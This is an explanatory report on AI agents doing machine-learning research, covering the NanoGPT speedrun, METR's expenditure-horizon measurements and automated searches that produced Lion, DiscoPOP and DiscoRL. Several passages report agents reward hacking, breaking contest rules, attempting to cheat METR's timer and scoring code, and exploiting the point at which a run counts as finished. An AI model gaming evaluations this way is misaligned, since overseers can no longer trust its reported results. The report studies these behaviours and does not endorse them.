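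Recursive's larger gain was on Karpathy's five-minute task. The best earlier result came from autoresearch@home, a collaboration between dozens of people and hundreds of their agents. That solution averaged 0.9372 bits per byte over ten seeds after Recursive removed some minor reward hacks. Recursive's system reached 0.9109. The difference came from multiple changes, and a better short-term memory for recent tokens produced one of the biggest gains. When it started from a plain model, the system still lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the autoresearch@home result.

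*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, is the most detailed published record of agents at work. It used a different track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time. The model and data are fixed, and contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings. Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, averaging 1.4 GPU-hours each. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

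The agents relied heavily on people for that 2%. One of the most important ingredients, a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon, came from a human contestant's public submission. Claude Code found it only because staff had to restart the agent after it stopped working, and the restart prompted it to look at recent submissions. Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or focused too narrowly on one method.

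In another phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This bears on the hypothesis that agents do well on short, cheap, well-specified tasks, because the experiments were as cheap and the score as clear as before. Progress stopped when the agents could no longer recombine known methods. The result is only suggestive, since the trial was short and most people's new ideas fail too.

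Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested eighteen models without access to the internet or the human submissions. The models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, in 153 runs lasting up to eight days. By then a human contestant had claimed 2,600 steps. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human claim. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36%, and GPT-5.5 8%.

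None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and most of the models had similar ideas. They differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models rejected an idea after one unlucky seed, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique this way. Stronger models retested borderline results on three seeds, went back to failed ideas when the rest of the recipe changed, and removed parts that had stopped helping. Fable 5 also tried combining two changes that had each made results worse alone, and found some pairs that worked.

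The exact ranking is less certain, because after a day two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart, while Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and extended the most promising one, so the scores reflect what a model can do on a good run. Results also depend on the task. On NanoGPT-Bench, a test by Intology that gives agents under three days on eight GPUs, agents recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

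### Known ideas, missing failures and a reused test

An agent may already have learned the solutions in training, because the speedrun's code and most of the papers behind it are public. Starting an agent from the latest record stops it from copying the next one, but it can still use what it learned from the research literature. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this either. Prime Intellect found that the winning ingredients in its offline runs all resembled published methods. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) avoids the problem by explicitly testing reproduction. It gives an agent the code for one record, with or without hints, and asks it to recreate the improvement in the next.

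A laboratory that wants cheaper training gains as much from an old idea as from a new one. But if agents are mainly applying published ideas, their progress should slow as they use those ideas up, unless people or other agents keep adding new ones.

The speedrun's history also leaves out failures. Karpathy's agent kept one change in 35, and the speedrun contributor who described his work to METR had one success in about 30 ideas. These similar rates don't show that the agent's ideas were as good as the contributor's. Contestants had already been improving the speedrun for many months, so a further gain there was probably much harder to find than one in nanochat.

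Finally, thousands of experiments have used the same held-out text to decide what to keep. Some changes may win because they suit that particular text, and extra training runs won't expose them, since every run is scored on it. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. The speedrun's validation set has about 10.5 million tokens. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the difference in loss between two versions of a model varies from token to token with a spread of 1 nat. Averaged over the whole set, the chance error is then

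*1 ÷ √10,500,000 ≈ 0.0003 nats*

The best of 1,000 useless changes would look about 0.001 nats better than it is. The true error is probably larger because neighbouring tokens are correlated. Even 0.001 nats is enough to matter on the speedrun, where Prime Intellect accepted a result in its offline runs only if the average of eight runs beat the target by about 0.0014 nats. That threshold implies that single runs vary by roughly 0.0013 nats from seed to seed. The bias can also build up when a loop keeps one change after another.

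The simplest way to check a speedrun record would be to test the model on fresh text. Using a larger model and a different test would also detect changes that only help small models. In October 2024, the speedrun's organisers scaled up their recipe to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the GPT-2 model of that size on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, for $233 of computing instead of $576. That version predates most of the records, including all those set by agents, and the organisers expect some later tricks not to work at scale.

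## How agents compare with people as budgets and tasks grow

A speedrun record shows that an agent can improve a training recipe, but not whether a person with the same time or money would have improved it more. To find that out, researchers have to measure how much progress agents and people each make as their budgets grow.

### The crossing on RE-Bench and PaperBench

In RE-Bench (2024), an early comparison of this kind, AI agents and human experts attempted the same seven research-engineering problems. Agents scored higher than people on short budgets but lower on long ones. PaperBench (2025), which asks agents to reproduce published machine-learning papers, found a similar reversal. METR notes that RE-Bench's comparison by cost left out the computing that the experiments used, so the price at which people overtook agents depends partly on which costs are included.

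Both results predate current models. RE-Bench's problems are now part of the larger suite that METR uses to estimate time horizons. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve.

A time horizon longer than a working day doesn't rule out people overtaking agents as budgets grow. METR scores the tasks behind these horizons as pass or fail, and it notes that its method doesn't fully specify the budgets for agents or people. An agent that passes an eight-hour task could still fall behind a person if both kept working for a month.

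### The apple-picking model

If an agent beats a person when each has $1,000 to spend, running the agent ten times may not produce ten times the gain. METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which the possible improvements to a piece of software are like apples on a tree. The agent picks fast but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly and reaches more of the tree. When the agent runs again, it mostly returns to branches it has already stripped.

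In an invented example, each improvement is a 0.1% speedup. The agent finds one for every $100 it spends, but it can find only 15. A person needs $250 for each one and doesn't run out, so the person catches up with the agent at $3,750 and is ahead at larger budgets.

| Budget | Agent's gain | Person's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| $1,500 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| $3,750 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| $10,000 | 1.5% | 4.0% |

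Real curves bend more gradually, because the last few improvements within reach take longer to find.

The model also predicts that earlier work by agents makes the next agent look worse compared with people, while earlier work by people does not. This makes sense if people find improvements at every level of difficulty. Their work then leaves fewer improvements for both agents and people to find, whereas agents use up only those that other agents can find.

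METR says the model need not be taken literally, and it is probably too pessimistic in one respect. Its tree never grows, but in real research one improvement can make another possible, as with the pairs of changes that Claude Fable 5 got to work only in combination.

### Reading the expenditure horizon off two curves

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the human curve catches up with the agent's on a graph of improvement against spending. In the invented example, the horizon is $3,750, so the agent is the better buy for smaller budgets and the person for larger ones.

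If people pay a constant price for each 1% of improvement, the crossing satisfies

*agent's gain at the horizon (in %) = expenditure horizon ÷ human cost of 1%*

The horizon therefore can never exceed the agent's largest gain multiplied by what a person spends to gain 1%. Making the agent cheaper moves its curve to the left but doesn't raise this limit. If the agent in the example found apples for $10 each, it would finish after spending $150, and the person would still catch up at $3,750.

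A sensible buyer would stop paying for the agent well before the horizon, once the next dollar would achieve more if spent on a person. In the example, that happens at $1,500. The same 1.5% would have cost $3,750 in human labour, so the agent has saved $2,250. METR considers this saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

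### What people pay for a 1% gain

The human curve for the NanoGPT speedrun is based on METR's estimate that each 1% gain takes 16 hours of work. METR interviewed two contributors, who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. They estimated that six of those records took between 5 and 40 hours each, and about 140 hours in total, for a combined gain of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%.

METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind every record, using the code changes and the discussion around them. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. But its total for the six records from the interviews was 37% too low. One contributor had spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a small patch, and the model guessed about 7. METR therefore multiplied the estimates by 1.58, which gives the 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded the cost to $2,500.

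The correction is based on six records, and METR's 95% interval for it runs from 1.07 to 2.62. With that uncertainty alone, the estimate could be anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The estimate also leaves out the research papers that some of the ideas came from and most background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over 18 records. That is 28 hours per record, more than the 24 hours that the interviewed contributors reported spending directly on an average record. Both omissions make people look cheaper than they are, which makes the agents' horizons look shorter.

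METR found that the price of a 1% gain barely changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which surprised it because improvements usually get harder to find. In a standard economic model of research, the effort needed for each further 1% gain grows in proportion to *A^β*, where *A* is the speed already achieved and *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Speed doubled while the effort per 1% stayed about the same, so 2^β is close to 1 and *β* is close to zero. METR therefore draws the human curve as a straight line, although it doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. Before record 19, when contestants were mostly importing known techniques, a 1% gain had cost only about $200.

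### METR's July 2026 experiment

METR started six models from record 78, set in March 2026, with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and compute over five days, and had constant access to four machines with eight H100 GPUs each. Agents often stop too early, so the harness prompted them to continue. METR kept the timer and scoring code out of the agents' reach because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

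The models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300, except for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose gains had proved to be noise. The two strongest were Opus 4.8, with a confirmed gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5, with a confirmed gain of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

Opus 4.8's curve crosses the human one at $3,300. At $2,500 per 1% gain, a person with that budget would gain 1.32%, so the agent must also have gained about 1.32% by that point. With the full $10,000, the person would gain 4%, while the agent ended at about 1.5%. At METR's wage, $3,300 buys 22 hours of labour, slightly less than the interviewed contributors spent on an average record.

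Experiments took 70–90% of the cost in most runs. At that share, a $10,000 run would include $7,000 to $9,000 of computing, while each of the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all of their records. Contributors mostly tried ideas on one GPU and used a full machine only for the final tests. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. METR left computing costs out of the human curve because they were so small.

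However, cheaper experiments would not have helped the agents much. By the ceiling derived above, Opus 4.8's maximum gain of 1.5% limits its horizon to $3,750, and GPT-5.5's maximum gain of 1% limits its horizon to $2,500, no matter how little their experiments cost. Both models were already close to those limits. Under the hypothesis about cheap, well-specified tasks, the agents should have progressed steadily, but they ran out of useful ideas after matching roughly one or two human contributions. The amount of human work a task needs therefore seems to matter separately from the price of its experiments.

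METR tried to ensure that the gains were discoveries rather than memories. It set aside earlier runs from record 12 because Opus 4.7 had openly applied improvements it remembered from later records. No model showed knowledge of anything after record 78. Record 78 already contained some changes made by agents, which under the apple-picking model would leave less for the next agent to find.

### Which of the gains were worth keeping

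The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for METR and judged whether each could be merged, that is, accepted into the public code. These were the largest:

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Cut 60 training steps and gave a larger share of the rest to the final stage | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Let some attention layers look back less far in the final stage | 0.6% | Mergeable, but less general |
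| Opus 4.8 | Kept training past the planned end until the model hit the target | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaged the output layer's recent weights for the final check | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stopped updating part of the network just before the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Rewrote the code that loads training data | 0.4% | Good |

The estimated gains come from scores logged during the runs, and for both models they add up to more than the final improvement METR could confirm.

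The maintainer liked the new data loader best. GPT-5.5 found it by measuring how long each part of a training step took, and it is the kind of systems work that people often contribute. The rejected changes exploited the exact point at which a run counts as finished. METR regards them as a special case of reward hacking, although the maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable.

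About 70% of the ideas were mergeable, but they accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The mergeable ideas alone gave speedups of roughly 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which would cost about $2,250 and $1,250 in human labour.

The agents spent most of their effort on tuning. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 versions of its solution, largely by varying the same few settings. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. People's contributions more often changed the architecture or the underlying system, so they are more likely to help with other models. The expenditure horizon doesn't capture this difference, because it measures only the seconds saved on the speedrun.

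### How much depends on the human price

METR recalculated the horizons assuming cheaper and more expensive human labour. Dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost also gives the agent's gain at the crossing, which is in brackets in the table.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.32%) | $2,300 (0.92%) |
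| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.44%) | $9,400 (0.94%) |

A tenfold change in the assumed price multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 120 and GPT-5.5's by almost 60. At the lowest price the two models even change places. The dollar figures are therefore weak evidence of how much human labour an agent can replace. (The $14,400 is also more than a run was allowed to cost, so it apparently assumes that the agent's gain stays level once the money is gone.)

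The gains in brackets are more informative because they are points on each agent's own curve, which doesn't depend on assumptions about human wages. GPT-5.5's gain rose from 0.16% to 0.92% as its spending increased from $160 to $2,300, but the next $7,100 added only about 0.02 percentage points. The apple-picking model predicts this flattening.

### METR's November 2026 update

By November there were newer models, and Kinniment and colleagues published measurements on METR's extended set of tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that frontier models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. The earlier data showed a doubling time of four months, which is an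 eightfold increase in a year.

Results were weaker on research tasks that call for judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America also reports that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, which is hard to reconcile with that rating. Models seem to have improved at this work over the year, but it is much less clear whether METR's researchers can use the results yet.

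A separate test of newer models supports the same conclusion. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities.

### Why the measurements are getting worse

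METR warns in the title of its update that capabilities are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Measurement is getting harder partly because there are too few long tasks. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When a model passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR began warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

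Adding longer tasks helps only if someone knows how long people take to do them. Paying experts to spend weeks on a task is expensive, and Cotra notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. In March, METR estimated that correcting for errors in these times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out no change or a reduction of up to 60%.

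In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found a bias in the other direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If both corrections applied in full, they would roughly cancel out. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would have a larger effect, changing horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

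The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the time horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. METR may have recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, however, and this bias, which the reanalysis could not test, might still affect the trend.

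Open-ended work is even harder to measure because people have to judge the results. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Access to a company's internal evidence doesn't fully solve the problem for outsiders. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

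### Does the crossing persist?

People probably still overtake the newest agents, but at larger budgets than in July. METR's expenditure curves stop at Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so they don't cover Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The best indirect evidence is Prime Intellect's August test on another track of the speedrun, where Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the best human claim and GPT-5.5 closed only 8%. Newer agents can evidently find many more of the possible improvements. People were still ahead, but nobody can say at what budget they overtook the agents without an estimate of what the human progress on that track cost.

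An agent that could improve the record further before its progress levelled off would have a longer expenditure horizon. One that could gain 10% from record 78 might have a horizon of up to $25,000 at METR's human price. If an agent's returns diminished no faster than a person's, the curves might never cross, leaving no horizon. METR says that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions. Progress on the speedrun alone would be far from enough, since much of AI research has no ready-made score to maximise.

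The curves also compare people and agents working separately, although most researchers now work with agents. People who choose well when to rely on an agent should do at least as well as either alone, though METR cites Becker and colleagues (2025) as evidence that AI help can also make people less productive. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) pilots a way to measure how well people work with AI. METR randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so it measures the benefit of a newer model rather than of AI help overall.

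## Automated discovery of training objectives, optimisers and reinforcement-learning algorithms

Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun mostly tuned one recipe for one small model. Other automated searches look for a learning rule that people could use on many models, such as an optimiser, a training objective (the quantity that training is meant to minimise) or a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which determines how a system learns from rewards for its actions. Such searches predate research agents, and two of the best-known results, Lion and DiscoRL, came from searches without a language model.

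### A search on two levels

These searches have two levels. An outer search proposes a learning rule, and an inner loop trains a model with that rule and returns a score. Every score therefore costs at least one training run:

*search cost = rules tried × training runs per rule × cost of one training run*

The search for the Lion optimiser shows how long experiments limit automated discovery. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested each candidate for up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2, an early Google AI chip. They used about 3,000 chip-days, enough for some 216,000 tests of that length. The models they wanted to improve could need more than 10,000 times as much computing. At 10,000 times, a single test would take about 139 chip-days, and the same budget would allow only about 22 tests. When they tried over two million random programs on a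 task that needed little computing, even the best was far worse than the standard optimiser, so 22 tests would have had almost no chance of finding a better one.

Researchers usually search with proxy experiments and hope that the winner also works at full size. Testing in stages reduces the compute further. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) estimated that fully testing 230 reinforcement-learning algorithms, with a million training steps on each of three seeds, would take 1,330 GPU-hours, or about 5.8 per algorithm. They first gave every candidate 50,000 steps on one seed, a sixtieth of the work. Promising candidates got 200,000 steps on two seeds, and only five finalists got the full test. The whole search took about 87 GPU-hours. But the first stage can throw out an algorithm that starts slowly and would have ended up ahead.

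### Lion, an evolved optimiser

After each batch of data, training computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. AdamW, the standard optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient, called the momentum, and one of the squared gradient, which it uses to scale the momentum.

Chen and colleagues wrote optimisers as short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. Their search began with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. At each step, it picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement in the copy. It then trained a small model with the new program, which replaced the oldest in the population. Most new programs did the same thing as earlier ones, and the software recognised these duplicates, so it had to run only 20,000–30,000 of the 200,000–300,000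 programs in each search.

The optimiser they chose, Lion, has three lines:

*direction = sign(0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient)*

*new weight = weight − learning rate × (direction + λ × weight)*

*new momentum = 0.99 × momentum + 0.01 × gradient*

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and *λ* sets the strength of weight decay. If a parameter has a momentum of 0.02 and a gradient of −0.1, the sum in the first line is 0.008 and the direction is +1. A sum of 8 would give the same direction, so apart from weight decay every parameter moves by the same amount. Lion also stores one running average where AdamW stores two, which cut the number of chips needed for one image model from 16 to 8.

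The search often overfitted its proxy tasks. Scores on the small proxy task kept rising while results on a task about 500 times larger got worse, and in half of 50 runs this happened early. Chen and colleagues therefore added a selection stage in which a candidate had to beat the baseline on a task ten times the size of the proxy before they tried it on one 100 times the proxy's size. They also simplified the winning program by hand, removing an arcsine and a clipping step that made no difference and replacing three statements with a sign function.

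Lion worked best on images. It raised the accuracy of one image classifier from 75.5% to 77.4%, although the gain shrank to 0.7 points when training used heavily altered images. On a much larger image collection, it matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the computing. In language models, Lion sped up training by 1.5 to 2 times on two small academic datasets, but it made no difference to prediction error on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, with models of up to 7.5 billion parameters. Those larger-scale models scored slightly better on language benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues consider arguably less reliable than prediction error. They suspect that a better optimiser helps less when the dataset is very large and high-quality.

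A later survey, *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), reports that the abrupt switch between −1 and +1 can stop some models from converging, and describes a variant that replaces it with a smooth curve. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, though it kept parts of Adam. It scored candidates on runs of only 500 steps. Both searches may have found sign-based updates because they work well in general, or only because they do well in the short runs that both searches used.

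### DiscoPOP, a loss function proposed by GPT-4

DiscoPOP came from a search in which a language model wrote the candidates. Its subject was preference optimisation, a post-training step in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, compares the model with a frozen copy from the start of this step:

*ρ = log(chance of preferred answer now ÷ chance at start) − log(chance of rejected answer now ÷ chance at start)*

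*ρ* is zero at the start of training and grows as the model shifts towards the preferred answer. DPO minimises log(1 + e^(−x)), where *x* is *ρ* multiplied by a setting called *β*. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to invent other functions of *x* to use instead.

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 earlier loss functions with their scores, and it wrote a new one as code. If the code passed basic checks, the system used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model and scored that model on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10. They tested about 100 functions this way. Because they searched on a model of the kind they wanted to improve, they relied less on a proxy than Chen and colleagues did, but they ran far fewer trials. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024)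 instead searches on simulated-robot tasks, which need little compute, and then applies the result to language models.

The function that Lu and colleagues named DiscoPOP blends DPO's loss with an exponential:

*loss = (1 − w) × log(1 + e^(−x)) + w × e^(−x), where w = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x ÷ 0.05))*

DPO's loss falls steadily as the model comes to favour the preferred answer, but DiscoPOP's has a dip and a peak. By this formula, it is 0.85 at the start, where *x* = 0. It dips to 0.79 on the side of the *rejected* answer, at *x* = −0.12, and peaks at 0.88 on the side of the preferred one, at *x* = 0.07, before falling steadily. Training therefore pushes the model slightly towards the rejected answer at first, and the model has to get past the peak to learn the right preference. At *β* = 0.05, the only value used in the search, the peak is at *ρ* = 1.4. At *β* = 0.01 it is five times as far away,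 at *ρ* = 7. Lu and colleagues found that training failed at that setting when they tried to teach a model to write positive film reviews. The model kept writing negative ones, and they suspect it was stuck in the dip. Training also failed when *β* was 2.5 or higher.

DiscoPOP's gains over DPO were small. It scored 7.92 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.89 for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another conversation test, its answers beat GPT-4's 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for DPO's, with a standard error of about one point on each figure. After adjusting for answer length, DiscoPOP's win rate was 14.8%, but a publicly released DPO model reached 14.7%. DPO was slightly ahead on summarisation.

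People also chose the final function. DiscoPOP ranked sixth on MT-Bench among the seven discovered functions that Lu and colleagues listed, and the top-ranked function did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues picked DiscoPOP because it did well across the additional tests, so those tests are no longer independent evidence in its favour.

### DiscoRL, a neural network as the learning rule

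Lion and DiscoPOP are formulas that people can read. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a neural network that takes in gradients and outputs changes to the model. Chen and colleagues note that such networks usually learn from a few small tasks and struggle with larger models and longer training. DiscoRL, by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, with a much wider range of training tasks.

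Most reinforcement-learning algorithms tell a game-playing network what to predict, typically its future reward, and how to use the prediction. DiscoRL leaves much of this open:

1. A player outputs a probability for each action, along with extra predictions that have no assigned meaning.
2. A second network, the meta-network, reads a short stretch of play, including the player's outputs, its rewards and whether the game ended.
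3. The meta-network outputs targets for the action probabilities and for the extra predictions, and the player's parameters move towards those targets.
4. After several such updates, the system works out how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the player's rewards, and adjusts the meta-network accordingly.

The last step uses the chain rule from calculus:

*effect of the rule on reward = effect of the rule on the player × effect of the player on reward*

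This calculation gives the direction in which to change the rule, whereas Lion's search made random changes and kept those that helped. It takes a lot of computation and memory because it has to trace the effect of a change through a series of learning updates.

Oh and colleagues trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They trained a second rule, Disco103, on the same games plus ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in 3D worlds. According to a detailed summary of their *Nature* article, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), training Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU v3 cores (about 66,000 core-hours), with 128 players learning in parallel. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores (about 123,000 core-hours), with 206 players.

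According to the same summary, Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than any published rule designed by people. This score is an interquartile mean, the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the results. Disco57 was discovered on those games, so unfamiliar games are a better test. Among unfamiliar games, it beat published methods on ProcGen and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest in NetHack, a complex dungeon game. Disco103 did about as well on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. It reached human level on Crafter, a survival game, and came close to the best known result on Sokoban, a puzzle game. Neither rule had trained on Crafter or Sokoban.

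Some of the extra predictions spiked shortly before large rewards, and others carried information about how random the player's later choices would be. They seem to contain information that the usual predictions of reward lack. People still designed the players' architecture, a conventional prediction of reward, the general form of the updates and the training procedure for the meta-network. The strongest evidence all comes from games with a fixed list of possible actions, and it does not show that such a rule would help train language models.

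Earlier searches in reinforcement learning used inner loops that needed much less computing. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes evolving loss functions through 20,000–50,000 mutations in about three days. The search could run on ordinary processors because the games were simple. DiscoRL's predecessor, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, learned only on toy problems and achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari. DiscoRL achieved much better results with more computing and more varied games, though its method also changed.

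Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, independently tested the released Disco103 rule on six games. DQN, a standard algorithm from 2015, did better on four of them:

| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

The test conditions were very different from those for which Oh and colleagues built their rule. Gaspard's players were tiny networks that read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen and had much less time to learn. Disco103 may still be the better rule for large players with long training, but someone with a small budget can't assume that it will beat a standard algorithm.

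Gaspard also tried a low-compute version of the discovery process, using 16 artificial games generated by random neural networks and about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule trained players better than an untrained meta-network did on all 26 games in the study, but it did worse than DQN on all six games in the table. More compute or more varied games might close the gap, but Gaspard made only one discovery run, so it is too early to tell.

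### Language-model searches in 2026

Researchers have since used language models for the outer search in reinforcement learning as well. Program search is difficult in this setting. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) points out that each test usually requires a compute-intensive simulation, and that programs with different structures are hard to run together efficiently on a GPU.

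In the staged search by Li and colleagues, a language model could rewrite five parts of a working algorithm, such as how it measures prediction errors and how it explores. They started from three established algorithms (SAC, PPO and DQN) and improved the average score on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. SAC's median gain across 17 tasks was 39.8%.

Much of that gain depended on weak starting code. Li and colleagues repeated the search on nine of the SAC tasks, starting from strong open-source versions. The median gain on these tasks was 20.1% when the search started from their own code and 2.6% when it started from the open-source code. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot learns to run, the search raised the score of their own version from 5,094 to 9,054, still below the 11,002 that the open-source version scored before any search.

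Three seeds are also too few for some of these tasks. On one robot-arm task, the winning program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, and the single good run raised its average to 141 times the baseline. The search also chose each winner by its score in the final test, which favours lucky programs, and that same score is the one reported.

Sixteen of the 17 best SAC programs limited the influence of very large prediction errors, as well-known loss functions already do. Many also gradually changed how pessimistically SAC combines its two estimates of future reward, which Li and colleagues say is new for SAC. They tested each of four of these programs on eight other tasks. Three improved the results on six or seven of the eight, while the fourth, which relied on fixed step counts, improved them on only two.

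Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, came closer to the training of current language models. Their agents, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, looked for improvements to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. GRPO has the model answer each problem several times and compares the rewards within the group:

*advantage of an answer = (its reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

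Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one of eight answers is correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the advantage is 2.65 for the correct answer and −0.38 for each wrong one.

The agents proposed changes, wrote the code and interpreted the results. Each experiment used eight GPUs to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 maths problems. The model went through the problems eight times and gave eight answers per problem on each pass, for a total of 320,000 answers per experiment. The search covered GRPO and 63 variants, and the best variant raised a weighted score over six maths tests from 47.8 to 52.5.

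Most of that increase, 3.3 of the 4.6 points, comes from solving five more problems on the 2025 AIME, a 30-question competition. The share of its problems with at least one correct answer in 32 tries rose from 26.7% (8 problems) to 43.3% (13 problems). The same weighted score also guided the search, so the winner is the best of 64 on questions that had already influenced the selection.

It is also unclear which change helped. Xia and colleagues credit the gain partly to "analytic-variance scaling", which divides by

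*√(average squared reward − squared average reward)*

This is another way to write the group standard deviation, and it differs from GRPO's version only in the small safeguard against dividing by zero. It can hardly explain a gain over GRPO, though it was a real change from an earlier variant in the same lineage, which scaled rewards over a whole batch. In developing the winning variant, the agents also introduced a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers, weaker encouragement of random output, and a rule that left invalid answers out of the group statistics. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the cause of the gain, and say that the cost of training limited their follow-up tests. They have not yet shown that the gains carry over to larger models or to work outside mathematics.

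Agents have also searched for optimisers, but in Prime Intellect's August test their gains came from known methods. *DiscoGen* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates algorithm-discovery tasks in fields including reinforcement learning, language modelling and image classification. A wider range of tasks should make it harder to mistake a good fit to one benchmark for a general discovery.

### Cheap trials and the cost of a search

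Most of these searches were cheap only per trial, and some were not cheap even by that measure:

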